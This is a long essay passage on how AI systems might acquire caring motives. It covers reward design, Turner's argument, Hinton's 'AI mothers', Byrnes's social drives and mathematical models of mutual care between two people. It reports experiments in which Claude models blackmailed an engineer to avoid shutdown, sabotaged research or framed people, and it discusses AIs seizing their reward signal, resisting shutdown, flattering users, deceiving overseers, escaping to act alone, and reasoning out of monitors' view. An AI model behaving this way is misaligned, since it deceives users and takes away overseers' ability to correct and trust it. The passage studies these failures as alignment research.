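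A reward function can also go out of date. Abrantes and colleagues note that when all agents are learning, each changes the others' environment, so the best reward function keeps changing. In Bailey's *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2025), simulated creatures inherit the strengths of several rewards from their mothers, adjust them through experience, and pass on the adjusted strengths. The population gave up a behaviour that was rewarding at first but turned out to be harmful, although survival itself was never rewarded. Animals don't rewrite their genes in this way, so Bailey's creatures are more like parents who teach their children from experience than like evolving animals.

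The training analogy leads to a more pessimistic prediction. Natural selection favoured whatever increased fitness, but people ended up wanting food, sex, friends and children, and many use contraception, which prevents the reproduction that sexual desire was selected for. By the same reasoning, an AI trained to get a high score may end up wanting things that went along with the score during training, and behave quite differently when those things no longer raise the score. Evan Hubinger and colleagues used evolution as an example of this in 2019, as did Eliezer Yudkowsky in his 2022 *List of Lethalities*, a set of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone.

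The engineer analogy seems more accurate. Genes can't specify most of what a person values, and much of it comes from years of learning with inherited rewards in a particular place among particular people. An account that goes straight from selection to adult values leaves out this learning, and with it much of the chance to influence what a learner comes to want. But the warning in the training analogy still applies, because a reward function may not capture what its designer wants, and a learner may not come to want what the function rewards.

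The simulations mostly concern the first of these problems, and they show that a search over reward functions can find social ones under the right conditions. To find out what goals the agents had acquired, a researcher would have to test them in situations where caring for their companions and repeating old habits led to different actions. For example, one could move agents from Cleanup to Harvest and see whether they protected the apples or looked for water to clean.

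### Turner's argument about reward

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, addressed the second problem in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). At the time, some people who worried about AI assumed that an agent trained by reward would come to want the reward itself. If sufficiently capable, it might seize control of whatever produced its reward signal and prevent anyone from turning it off. Turner thought they based this assumption on the definition of reinforcement learning without asking what reward does to a learner.

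In the methods Turner had in mind, an agent acts and gets a reward, and the training program adjusts the agent's network to make the actions that led to the reward more likely. In Turner's metaphor, reward "chisels" patterns of thought into the network. If a robot gets reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens whatever in its network led it to notice the rubbish, go to it and put it away. The robot may come to want a tidy room, or may just have a habit of picking things up. Nothing in the procedure requires the robot to have any idea of reward, let alone to want it.

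Turner concluded that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning won't come to value reward mainly for its own sake, and that a reward function isn't a statement of how good each outcome is. The second conclusion seems right, and follows from the difference between reward and utility. A designer might give extra reward for a clumsy first attempt because the learner needs encouragement, without thinking that attempt was better than a good one.

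The first claim is too strong as a general rule. Turner's argument concerned methods that adjust behaviour directly, without a model of the world. Critics answered that people also plan, and that capable AI probably will too. A system that picks the plan it predicts will bring the most reward is pursuing reward fairly literally. Even an agent that doesn't work this way could learn to care about reward if it can observe the reward and attending to it helps. Wang and colleagues' agents, for instance, received their latest rewards as an input. So the argument shows that training by reward need not produce an agent that wants reward, but it doesn't rule out that outcome.

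The point about the hungry person who wants lunch also applies to an AI that gets reward when people do well. It might come to care about the people, about the signs that they are doing well, or, in some designs, about the reward itself. All three motives could produce the same behaviour during training.

### How far trained motives carry over

Large language models fit neither analogy neatly. They first learn to predict enormous amounts of human writing. Developers then train them to behave well, using both examples and rewards. Researchers can test whether this behaviour carries over to situations unlike those in training.

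In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) did this with Claude, Anthropic's family of language models. They tested the models in fictional dilemmas where the model works on its own and has a tempting but harmful way to reach its goal, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option 22 per cent of the time, on average.

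The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining the harmful option in very similar dilemmas, but this lowered the rate only to 15 per cent. Examples in which the AI also reasoned about its values lowered the rate to about 3 per cent, and nearly tripling the amount of this material lowered it to about 1 per cent.

Training on a very different kind of conversation, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice, worked as well with about one twenty-eighth as much text. The model behaved better when tempted, even though it was no longer practising for those situations. It also behaved best overall in a broader automated audit. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. In the full procedure, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave, and without this step the model still took the harmful option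 19 per cent of the time.

Training directly on dilemmas like those in the test was less reliable. Anthropic had done this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training. After this training, a good score on the test was weaker evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere, as we would expect from the training analogy.

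Some of the original misbehaviour probably came from the text the model was trained on rather than from its rewards. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think it was treating the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and acting as AIs in fiction often do. They therefore trained models on documents about Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour the company wants Claude to have, and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. None of this material was aimed at the test dilemmas, but the rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent. In experiments with a smaller model, the benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

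About 12,000 of the stories portrayed an AI with something like good mental health, which could set boundaries, handle self-criticism and stay calm in difficult conversations. Adding them reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. This suggests that such stories might also help prevent codependency, because they showed an AI helping people without giving in to everything they wanted. But the researchers don't know whether the boundaries mattered, or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have worked.

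These results are hard to fit into either analogy. A developer can train a language model on explanations of why one action is better than another, and evolution has no equivalent. A child being told why hitting is wrong may be a closer comparison than a species under selection. Even so, an explanation that changes behaviour may not change the underlying motive. After the training on documents, models still gave different answers when asked what Claude believed and what they themselves believed.

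Improvements also carried over in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which AI agents devised training methods against ten common failures, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained for, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These tests still covered failures that the researchers had already identified, so they provide less evidence about how a model would behave in unexpected situations.

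By December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what goes on inside its models, was less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May results from Kutasov and colleagues, who found that some kinds of training carried over to three sorts of dilemma, mostly in small and medium-sized models, but that more obvious kinds didn't carry over well. They also said they couldn't rule out harmful behaviour in situations they hadn't tested.

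An AI's kindness in familiar conversations is therefore weak evidence that it will be kind elsewhere, even if it was trained to care about people. Reading the AI's written reasoning can help identify its motives, but Lindsey reports that this is becoming less dependable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so the team is working more on methods that examine the activity inside the network.

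## Proposals to give AI human-like care

Developers have to decide which motives an AI should have before they can check whether it has acquired them. In August 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on neural networks, suggested that AI should care about people as a mother cares about her baby. Other researchers have tried to work out what such care consists of and how a programmer could produce it.

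### Hinton's AI mothers

Hinton made his suggestion at Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas. He expected any smart AI agent to develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control, according to *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025). He thought technology companies would not be able to keep such agents submissive, as they hope to, because an AI much smarter than people could control them as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with sweets, as Egan reports in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*. The only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. "We need AI mothers rather than AI assistants," he said, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *‘They’re going to be much smarter than us’*.

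Hinton admitted that he didn't know how to build an AI with maternal instincts. In a later interview, *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (Zhao, 2025), he said that a mother can't bear the sound of her baby crying, that hormones reward her for nurturing it, and that she genuinely cares. A programmer who copied these features one at a time would get very different machines. An AI that couldn't bear crying might comfort the baby or might move out of earshot. An AI rewarded for nurturing might nurture people who wanted to be alone. Hinton presumably wants an AI that cares how the baby is doing, but he didn't explain in the interview what would produce that.

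Hinton also told Zhao that he thinks such care would last. He argued that an AI that could rewrite its own code wouldn't remove its maternal instincts, just as most mothers wouldn't switch off theirs to make life easier, because they know the child would suffer. This seems right if the AI already wants people to do well. But an AI would have a similar reason to keep almost any goal about the future. If it cared about something slightly different from people's welfare, it would hold on to that too, which makes it more important to get the care right the first time. Hinton expects other AI mothers to restrain any that go rogue, which assumes that most of them turn out well.

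A baby controls its mother only in a limited sense. It can get her out of bed at night, but she decides where it sleeps and takes the scissors away. Egan reports that Fei-Fei Li, another prominent AI researcher, objected at the same conference that AI should preserve human dignity and agency. Emmett Shear, who runs the alignment company Softmax, wanted people and AI to form collaborative relationships instead. Hinton could reply that if machines become much more capable than people, they will have most of the power whatever anyone prefers, and it will matter a great deal whether they care about us. That reply is fair, but it leaves open how much an AI should defer to the people it cares about.

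### Does care need a body?

The philosopher Paul Thagard argues that AI can't have maternal feelings because it lacks the biochemistry behind them. *Empathic Solutions to Artificial Intelligence Problems?* agrees, but adds that machines' strategic simulation of emotions is another obstacle. A commentary on TechCentral.ie also agrees with Thagard, and suggests that people use the mother metaphor because they have no satisfying engineering solution for controlling AI.

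A mammal's maternal care depends on hormones, as Thagard says, but hormones work partly by changing what the animal finds rewarding, and a programmer can change a reward function without them. Wang and colleagues' agents learned to clean dirty water partly because they were rewarded for one another's apples. Whether a machine could feel tenderness is a separate question. A machine that reliably protected people without feeling anything would still give Hinton most of what he wants. Thagard might answer that the feeling makes the protection reliable, but he would need evidence for that.

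The point about strategic emotions is more worrying. If developers reward an AI for sounding caring, it may learn to sound caring whenever that is to its advantage. People do this too, so the problem comes from what the training rewards, not from what the machine is made of.

In *The "Godfather of AI" Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, Dupré asks whether a maternal instinct exists at all. If the term means a fixed programme that childbirth switches on in every mother, it doesn't describe even rats very well, because virgin females can also become attracted to pups. This is mildly encouraging for engineers, since it suggests that care can develop in more than one way.

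According to illuminem, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied to Hinton with a list of objectives to hard-wire into AI, including "submission to humans", empathy and simple rules such as not running people over. Submission and empathy can conflict, for example when someone orders an AI to do something that will make them miserable, so a designer would have to decide which takes priority.

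### A learner with built-in rewards

The most detailed proposal comes from Steven Byrnes, who studies how people's social motives might arise and whether programmers could copy the useful ones. *Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) describes the brain as a learner with a built-in reward function. Pain produces negative reward, eating when hungry produces positive reward, and there are dozens of other such rules. People learn the rest of what they want. If the thought of something regularly comes just before reward, a person comes to want that thing as an end in itself, but only for as long as the thought keeps predicting reward. This is close to Garson's view of desires, with reward in place of pleasure.

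Byrnes wants to prepare for a future AI that learns as the brain does. Its programmers could choose any reward function, and he considers this choice the most important opportunity to make the AI safe. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* likewise argues that AI researchers have largely mastered network designs and learning rules but have neglected the signals that drive learning, and that they can still learn surprising things about these signals from neuroscience.

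A reward function has to respond to thoughts if it is to produce care for someone who is out of sight. Byrnes uses the example of a spider to explain how this could work. Genes can build a detector for a large spider in view, but not for the thought "there is probably a spider behind the sofa". If only the sight of the spider produced negative reward, a person could close their eyes and feel better. Byrnes proposes that the brain also learns to predict the detector's output, and that this prediction can itself produce reward or punishment. This would let a friend's suffering upset someone who only hears about it. The vole experiments, by contrast, measured a preference for a partner within reach.

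### Sympathy and approval

Byrnes proposes that one circuit, in the hypothalamus and brainstem, produces four kinds of social reward. Which one Ruth gets depends on whether she regards Sam as a friend or an enemy, and on whether he is thinking about her:

| | Sam is thinking about something else | Sam is thinking about Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Sam is a friend | Sympathy: his pleasure pleases her and his suffering upsets her | Approval: she enjoys his good opinion and dislikes his bad one |
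| Sam is an enemy | Schadenfreude: his suffering pleases her | Provocation: she enjoys picking a fight with him |

The circuit is a hypothesis, and nobody has identified its cells. Byrnes would leave the two hostile rewards out of an AI if he could. An AI without spite could still stand up to a bully out of sympathy for the victims. Byrnes thinks love has its own circuit but sees no engineering use for it, because its principles don't seem interestingly different from those behind sympathy and approval.

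Suppose Sam phones Ruth in tears, and sympathy makes this unpleasant for her. If she goes round and cheers him up, she feels better, which makes her more likely to help next time. But she can also feel better by ignoring his calls and thinking about something else, or by persuading herself that he is exaggerating or deserves it. Byrnes thinks people do all of these things, and finds it more puzzling that anyone ever pays attention to a suffering friend. Batson's low-empathy students mostly left when they could, as this account would predict.

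Sympathy can also go wrong when Ruth does help. She may give Sam what would cheer her up rather than what would cheer him up, or make him feel better tonight but leave him worse off over the week. And if Sam finds that crying persuades her to help, he has a reason to cry more.

Wanting Sam's approval gives Ruth another reason to answer the phone. He would think less of her if he knew she had ignored him, and even imagining his reaction is unpleasant. Imagining his approval also makes her proud of being a good friend. Byrnes (2025), in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, thinks this kind of pride explains much of how people stick to plans. Someone who saves for three months to buy a car is rewarded from the first week, because she can already be proud of her saving and tell her friends about it. Wanting approval also makes people reluctant to help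 others in ways the others would dislike, but it can lead to flattery, status-seeking and avoiding blame.

A programmer couldn't get the same result by secretly pressing a reward button whenever a robot followed the rules. Byrnes predicts that such a robot would come to want people to notice it following the rules, and be willing to deceive them. Ruth's reward function differs because it responds to her thoughts. If she plans to ignore Sam, the plan itself can make her ashamed, even if he would never find out.

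To build this into an AI, programmers would first have to identify the AI's own concepts of human emotions, perhaps by letting it watch a lot of video and then examining its network. They would also have to make it think about people's feelings and connect those thoughts to its reward. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes (2026) suggests that watching videos could produce sympathy but not a desire for approval, because the people in them aren't thinking about the AI. To develop that desire, the AI would have to talk to people who judged what it did.

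Language models may already have something like approval reward, since they learn from the writing of people who have it. Pessimists expect this resemblance to humans to break down as the models become more capable. Byrnes takes no side, because he doesn't expect language models to lead to human-level AI. He is more confident that an agent trained mainly by reinforcement would have no approval reward unless programmers wrote it in. But the most capable AI systems today are language models, so the question he leaves open is urgent. The evidence is mixed, since in experiments by Kutasov and colleagues good behaviour carried over to new dilemmas after some kinds of training but not others.

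### What could go wrong

An AI with sympathy alone would want people to feel as much pleasure as possible. If it were powerful enough, Byrnes writes, it might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips. It might even replace humanity with matter arranged to feel bliss. It would have a reason to resist anyone who tried to stop it, because stopping it would reduce the amount of pleasure in the world. People have a weaker version of the same motive. Sympathy gives them some reason to slip an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink, and Byrnes thinks it played a part in the history of lobotomies. People usually don't drug their friends this way because they also want their friends' approval, and the friend would be furious.

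The AI might also care about the wrong beings. Byrnes thinks that people have inborn detectors for faces, voices, ways of walking and soft touch, and that these reliably lead them to care about their families but not about bacteria. People differ over cases in between, such as flies. An AI might treat people as most of us treat bacteria, or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Byrnes would use ordinary image and speech recognition to direct the AI's concern towards people, and would rely on people's wish to treat animals well for the animals' benefit. But recognising people may not be enough, because someone who finds another's suffering unpleasant can get relief by ceasing to see that person as a person, and an AI with the same reward would have the same incentive.

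Thirdly, good conduct might depend on a balance of power. Byrnes is unusually careful about being honest, and when he is tempted to lie he imagines someone catching him. A superintelligent AI might be able to lie with no realistic chance of discovery. If it wanted admiration, it might do better to brainwash people into adoring it than to deserve their admiration. Byrnes went back and forth on this problem for a long time, and presents it as an argument between a pessimist and an optimist. They also argue about whether the desire for bliss would eventually overcome the AI's other motives:

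| Issue | Pessimist | Optimist |
|---|---|---|
| Why people are honest | They fear discovery, and a superintelligence would have nothing to fear | They take pride in honesty, and dislike lying even to someone who wouldn't mind |
| Imaginary audiences | Pride fades without real approval and disapproval from time to time | People care how they would look to Jesus or a cartoon character, whom they can't brainwash |
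| Unchecked power | It makes people go off the rails | Lee Kuan Yew had great power in Singapore for 30 years and stayed fairly sane and humble |
| Slow change | An AI that respected social norms could still nudge the norms towards bliss, perhaps without intending to | An AI with foresight would notice the pattern and object to it |
| Strength of sympathy | Nobody knows the right setting | Very weak sympathy does nothing and very strong sympathy overwhelms everything, so some setting in between should work |

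The optimist's argument about honesty is persuasive. Byrnes notices that he hardly minds annoying people by disagreeing with them in public when he is confident he's right, which would be odd if he were honest only to avoid disapproval. The example of Lee Kuan Yew is weaker, since Lee governed among colleagues and voters who could still judge him. Byrnes concludes that some motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if they develop in the right way.

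The argument about the strength of sympathy has a gap, because a strength that was safe when the programmers chose it can become dangerous as the AI finds more effective ways to please people. Suppose an AI scores each action by multiplying the pleasure it causes by s, the strength of the AI's sympathy, and adding the approval it brings. Ordinary help causes 2 units of pleasure and brings 1 of approval. Drugging people by force causes 10 units of pleasure and brings −30 of approval. The AI prefers ordinary help as long as s is below about 3.9. If it then invents a drug that causes 100 units of pleasure, and people disapprove exactly as much as before, the limit drops to about 0.3.

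### A disagreeable nerd

Pride can attach to almost anything, so programmers would need some control over what the AI was proud of. Byrnes describes two ways someone could become proud of being a wine connoisseur. The person might have friends who admire connoisseurs, or might love wine, come to admire others who love it, and then be proud of being like them.

Byrnes doubts that the first route would make an AI honest. If it wanted the approval of a man called Hugh, it would learn from every occasion on which Hugh expressed approval, and only some of these would involve honesty. Seeming honest is also easier to learn than being honest, because Hugh reacts to how the AI seems.

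He has more hope for the second route. An AI that hated confusion and loved understanding might come to take pride in working things out and explaining them clearly. His favourite plan is therefore to build a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd" that studies the dangers of advanced AI and tells people what it finds, whether or not they like it. He thinks the alternatives are worse, but he still expects this plan to fail. People might ignore the AI's advice, or the AI might care so much about the future that it escaped to act on its own.

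Byrnes started with compassion but ended up proposing an AI whose main virtue is frankness. He considered an AI that just wants to be a helpful assistant and rejected it, partly because people don't usually think it kind or helpful to keep arguing a point after someone has asked to drop it. An AI modelled on ordinary helpfulness would therefore tell people what they wanted to hear. The frank "nerd" he preferred would be less pleasant company, but it would keep its own judgment, which a codependent agent loses.

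### Wanting others to get what they want

In *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis*, Kaj Sotala (2023) proposes that people who care about someone find it rewarding to think of that person getting what they want, in the way they want it. For example, Sotala has no interest in ball-jointed dolls, but he is happy when a friend who collects them gets a new one, because he imagines how much she will enjoy it. If she lost interest in dolls, he would want to know so that he could stop looking out for them. An AI with this motive would welcome correction about what people want.

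Sotala thinks such a motive may be fairly easy to build. People have to predict what others want and expect even to visit a shop or carry a table across a room together. He suggests that love uses the same predictions and adds one component, which makes it rewarding when others get what they want. An AI that follows instructions well must also predict what people want, so as AI becomes more capable, it may acquire most of what it needs to care about them.

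Most of the problem, though, is giving an AI the motive to fulfil people's desires. A con man can predict what his victim wants without caring about him. More capable AI will presumably get better at such predictions, but this gives it no reason to value the people whose wishes it predicts. Sotala's partial answer is that infants seem to want to fulfil others' desires from very early on, so the motive may be simple. He acknowledges that language models don't work much like human minds, that people often mispredict one another, and that we sometimes override a young child's wishes because we expect the child to be grateful as an adult. He also worries that an AI might adopt the preferences of one person or a small group and impose them on everyone else.

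### Empathy as a by-product

Beren Millidge (2023) argues in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* that a basic form of empathy needs no special component. An animal can't experience every situation in advance, so it must learn to guess how rewarding a new one will be from its resemblance to others. "I am in pain" and "she is in pain" have a lot in common, and a brain that stored them separately would need about twice the space and twice the experience. Some of the badness of one's own pain therefore carries over to hers, even if the underlying reward function is completely selfish. *Why Does Empathy Have an Off-Switch?* gives a similar account, in which empathy is on by default for anything we model as similar to ourselves.

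The theory predicts that empathy should be strongest towards those most like oneself. This fits studies in which people empathise more with their own group, and with species more closely related to ours. Millidge also cites experiments in which rats refused to pull a lever for food if doing so shocked another rat. An AI trained on human writing might represent people's experiences in much the same way as its own and so come to care about people, but it might not, since its body and life would be very different from theirs.

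Byrnes objects that the spillover wouldn't last. Suppose an agent expects a reward of 10 when it is about to eat a cookie and, because of the resemblance, a reward of 2 when its friend Joe is about to eat one. When Joe eats his cookie, the agent gets no reward, so the usual learning rule moves its expectation part of the way towards zero. If it moves halfway each time, the expectation falls from 2 to 1 after one cookie and to about 0.06 after five, as the agent learns that Joe's cookies don't feed it. In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes compares the agent to a child who likes tofu and may expect to like feta because it looks similar, but only until the first bite.

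Millidge replied in the comments that some empathy does fade in this way, as people become hardened to things they see often. Where it persists, he suggested, the brain checks whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and then provides a real reward or punishment. He thereby conceded most of Byrnes's argument, because a mechanism that rewards someone for a friend's pleasure is the kind Byrnes says must exist. Another commenter suggested that being nice might keep bringing rewards, so nobody would unlearn it. Byrnes answered that people drop many childhood habits once they stop being useful, and that teenagers are notorious for ignoring their parents' happiness even while they depend on it.

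Byrnes seems to be right about an agent that keeps learning. If an AI stopped learning when its developers released it, any spillover that had survived training would remain. But Byrnes sees a problem with either choice. If an AI keeps adjusting its reactions to match some signal of good and bad, it will eventually reach situations where the signal no longer matches what its designers intended. If it stops adjusting them, its understanding of the world will keep changing, and the old reactions may no longer apply to the right things. Millidge suggests using spillover only as a starting point that further training could strengthen, and doesn't claim to have solved alignment.

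### Pleasure or preferences

These accounts differ in what they make rewarding, and so in how an AI could get the reward without doing what people want:

| Motive | What produces the reward | A way to get it that people wouldn't want |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathy | Believing that others feel pleasure | Drugging them |
| Approval | Believing that others think well of it | Flattering or brainwashing them |
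| Preference fulfilment | Thinking of others getting what they want | Changing what they want |
| By-product empathy | Others being in states it finds rewarding itself | Giving them what it likes |

Sympathy aims at another's pleasure. By-product empathy also concerns how others feel, but it uses the AI's own rewards as a guide to what feels good. An AI that got reward for solving puzzles might be glad to see people solving puzzles whether or not they enjoyed it. Only Sotala's motive is directly about preferences. Approval protects preferences indirectly, since people tend to disapprove of anyone who overrides their wishes. Hinton says that mothers want the best for their children, which could mean the children's pleasure, their preferences, or the mother's own idea of what is good for them.

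Suppose Sam wants to give his sister a kidney. The operation will hurt and leave him weaker for some time. An AI that cared only about Sam's pleasure might try to stop him, whereas one that cared about his preferences would help him arrange it. Pleasure is at most a part of his private welfare, while his preferences reflect his full utility, including his concern for his sister. Similarly, if Sam refused a drug that would make him blissfully happy, his refusal would count directly against giving it to him only if the AI cared about his preferences.

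Preferences make a safer target in this respect, but they bring an agent closer to codependency. An agent devoted entirely to Sam's pleasure isn't submissive, since it will override him whenever it knows a better way to make him feel good. One devoted entirely to his preferences will flatter him if he wants flattery and help him if he wants to hurt someone. Human care, as Sotala describes it, has limits. People may find some of a friend's wishes too upsetting to go along with, and envy, fear or the prospect of harm to themselves can suppress their care altogether. Sotala would build an AI without the urges that make people betray each other, and suggests that preference fulfilment could be its only motive, perhaps with some curiosity to help it learn. An AI built this way would need some other reason to refuse a person's wishes.

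## Two people who each count the other's happiness

If Ruth wants Sam to get what he wants, and Sam wants the same for Ruth, each one's satisfaction depends partly on the other's. This looks circular, because we need to know how happy Sam is to work out how happy Ruth is, and vice versa. The problem has a simple solution for most couples, but that solution no longer works when both people care a great deal about each other's happiness.

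### The echo

Let U₁ be Ruth's private welfare and U her full utility, and let V₁ and V be Sam's. Ruth gives Sam's full utility a care weight of a, and Sam gives hers a care weight of b:

U = U₁ + aV

V = V₁ + bU

Putting Sam's equation into Ruth's gives U = U₁ + aV₁ + abU. Subtracting abU from both sides leaves (1 − ab)U = U₁ + aV₁, so

U = (U₁ + aV₁) / (1 − ab)

and by the same steps V = (V₁ + bU₁) / (1 − ab). This is the derivation in *Taking into account another's preferences*, the LessWrong post that the dinner example comes from.

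The division by 1 − ab comes from an echo. Suppose both weights are 0.6 and Ruth gets a dessert worth 1 unit to her. Sam is pleased for her, which is worth 0.6 to him. She is pleased that he is pleased, which adds 0.36 to her utility, and that adds about 0.22 to his. Each round trip multiplies the effect by ab, which is 0.36, so Ruth's total gain is

1 + 0.36 + 0.36² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.36) ≈ 1.56

and Sam's is 0.6 times that, or about 0.94. Richard Kennaway, who commented on the post, compared these terms to reflections in a pair of mirrors.

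If ab is 1, each round trip brings back as much joy as the last, and the total grows without limit. If ab is more than 1, the total grows faster and faster. With positive weights, the total stays finite only if ab is below 1. Either weight can be large as long as the other is small enough. Ruth can give Sam's utility a weight of 2 if he gives hers ¼, and the dessert then adds 2 to her utility. The post suggests that the total should converge if nobody's weight reaches 1, which is sufficient but not necessary. The product is also easier to interpret than either weight alone, because it doesn't depend on the units. If we measure Sam's utility in units a tenth of the size, b becomes ten times larger and a ten times smaller.

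*Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions* (Bergstrom, 1999) extends the analysis to larger groups, including endless chains of generations, using dominant-diagonal matrices. For people who care positively about each other, the dominant-diagonal condition roughly means that we can choose units in which each person's weights on all the others add up to less than 1. For two people, this condition is ab < 1.

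The echo amplifies misery too. Suppose Ruth's private welfare is 2, Sam's is −5 because he is depressed, and he gives her utility a weight of 0.6. If she doesn't care about him, her full utility is 2 and his is −3.8. If she also gives his utility a weight of 0.6, hers falls to about −1.6 and his to about −5.9, because he now minds that she is sad about him. Her love makes both of them feel worse, although neither one's private welfare has changed. This calculation leaves out anything her love may lead her to do to help him.

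### Choosing a dinner

At weights of 0.6, the couple's three dinners look like this:

| | Burgers | Italian | Sandwiches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's private welfare | 10 | 9 | 2 |
| Sam's private welfare | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Ruth's full utility | 18.44 | 18.75 | 8.75 |
| Sam's full utility | 14.06 | 16.25 | 11.25 |

Both prefer Italian, as they did earlier when each counted only the other's private welfare at these weights, and this takes only quite ordinary amounts of concern. Ruth privately prefers burgers to Italian by 1, but Sam prefers Italian to burgers by 2, so she accepts Italian if 2a is more than 1, or a is above ½. Sam privately prefers sandwiches to Italian by 1, but Ruth prefers Italian to sandwiches by 7, so he accepts Italian if b is above 1/7.

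The same reasoning works for any pair of options. Suppose Ruth would be happier by g with one option than with the other, and Sam would be less happy by l. Ruth wants that option if g is more than al, and Sam objects if l is more than bg, so they disagree whenever g/l lies between a and 1/b. When both weights are 0.2, this range runs from 0.2 to 5. At 0.6 it narrows to between 0.6 and about 1.7, and at 0.9 to between 0.9 and about 1.1. As two people care more about each other, they disagree about less, but some disputes remain until ab reaches 1.

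Simon, Saari and Keller (2020), in *Interdependent Altruistic Preference Models*, make the same point about a couple choosing how spicy their food should be, on a scale from 0 to 1. Eating alone, one partner would choose 1 and the other 0. The spice-lover gives 20 per cent of the weight to their own enjoyment and 80 per cent to the other's full utility, while the other partner splits the weight equally. Once each partner's happiness has fed back into the other's, their ideal levels are about 0.06 and 0.01, so the spice-lover has given up nearly all the spice. Even so, the spice-lover ends up giving only two-thirds of the weight to the other's enjoyment, because part of what makes the other happy is the spice-lover's own enjoyment.

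### When each counts only the other

In Simon and colleagues' version of the equations, each person divides a total weight of 1 between their own private welfare and the other's full utility. If Ruth and Sam both give their own welfare no weight, the equations become U = V and V = U. For any dinner, any number satisfies these as long as it is the same for both people. The equations no longer connect the couple's happiness to the dinner, so Ruth and Sam can't work out which dinner would be best, even by asking each other.

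They can resolve this if each gives just 1 per cent of the weight to their own welfare. Ruth then scores Italian at 7.0, burgers at 6.5 and sandwiches at 4.0, and Sam also puts Italian first. As these weights shrink towards zero, both come closer to maximising the plain average of their private welfares, so they agree more and more. There is no answer only when both weights are exactly zero. If only Ruth gives her own welfare no weight, her utility equals Sam's private welfare, and they eat sandwiches.

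Complete mutual devotion is therefore a very special case, and when real couples can't choose a restaurant, the cause is probably something else. One commenter on the LessWrong post suspected that neither partner has a strong desire, or that both are inhibited about saying what they want. Inhibition seems the more serious problem. To find the compromise, Ruth has to know what Sam would want if he didn't count her happiness. If he says only that he is happy with anything, she has to guess, and they can end up with a dinner that neither of them likes.

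If they count only each other's private welfare, they end up in the quarrel described earlier, with their positions swapped. The table shows how they get there if both give the other's private welfare the same weight and their own a weight of 1:

| Weight on the other | Ruth wants | Sam wants |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Burgers | Sandwiches |
| 0.2 | Burgers | Italian |
| 0.6 | Italian | Italian |
| 1 | Italian | Italian |
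| 3 | Italian | Burgers |
| 8 | Sandwiches | Burgers |

At a weight of 1, both add up the same two numbers, so they can't disagree. Above 1 they can disagree again, but each now argues for the other's side. At 3, Sam wants burgers for Ruth's sake and Ruth wants Italian for Sam's. At 8 they have swapped positions completely. A complete swap takes such large weights here because Italian suits both of them fairly well. With only two options and equal amounts at stake, they would swap as soon as their weights passed 1.

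### Pearce's spiral

What if both give the other's full utility a weight above 1? David Pearce gave an example in his 1983 doctoral dissertation, which Ray and Vohra (2020), in *Games of Love and Hate*, discuss. Each person's utility is their own enjoyment, x, plus twice the other's utility:

u₁ = x₁ + 2u₂

u₂ = x₂ + 2u₁

These equations have exactly one solution:

u₁ = −(x₁ + 2x₂)/3

u₂ = −(x₂ + 2x₁)/3

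In the solution, anything that either person enjoys makes both worse off, even though both supposedly like enjoying themselves and want each other to be happy. At dinner, Ruth would score sandwiches at −4.7, burgers at −5.3 and Italian at −6.3. Sam would also rank sandwiches first, so they would agree on the dinner with the lowest total private welfare.

Pearce explained what has gone wrong by tracing how each person's happiness affects the other's. If x₁ falls by 1, u₁ should fall by 1 at first. Then u₂ falls by 2, u₁ falls by another 4, and so on, without ever settling down. But according to the solution, u₁ ends up ⅓ higher than before. Two people reacting to each other's moods would never reach that result, because the successive changes have no finite sum.

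The equations can also have no solution or more than one. With weights of exactly 1, they usually have none, since Ruth would have to be happier than Sam and Sam happier than Ruth. Ray and Vohra cite an example by Vásquez and Weretka that has two solutions. Each person's utility is the square root of the other's, so both can be at 0 or both at 1. The same couple doing the same things could then be either happy or miserable, and the equations don't determine which.

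The runaway echo is a different problem from indecision, as one commenter pointed out after the LessWrong post suggested that ab ≥ 1 might describe a couple who never manage to make a decision. Suppose Ruth gives Sam a weight of 0.01, he gives her 1,000, and they want opposite things. The terms grow forever, but after the first they favour Ruth's choice for both people, so the couple have nothing to be undecided about. The explosion happens because each reaction causes a larger one, while indecision comes from giving no weight to one's own welfare. Real people's reactions presumably fade, as another commenter suggested when proposing an upper limit on the happiness that anyone gets from reflections. Pearce's example therefore seems to me a reason to distrust the equations at high weights rather than a discovery about devoted couples.

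### Private welfare or full utility?

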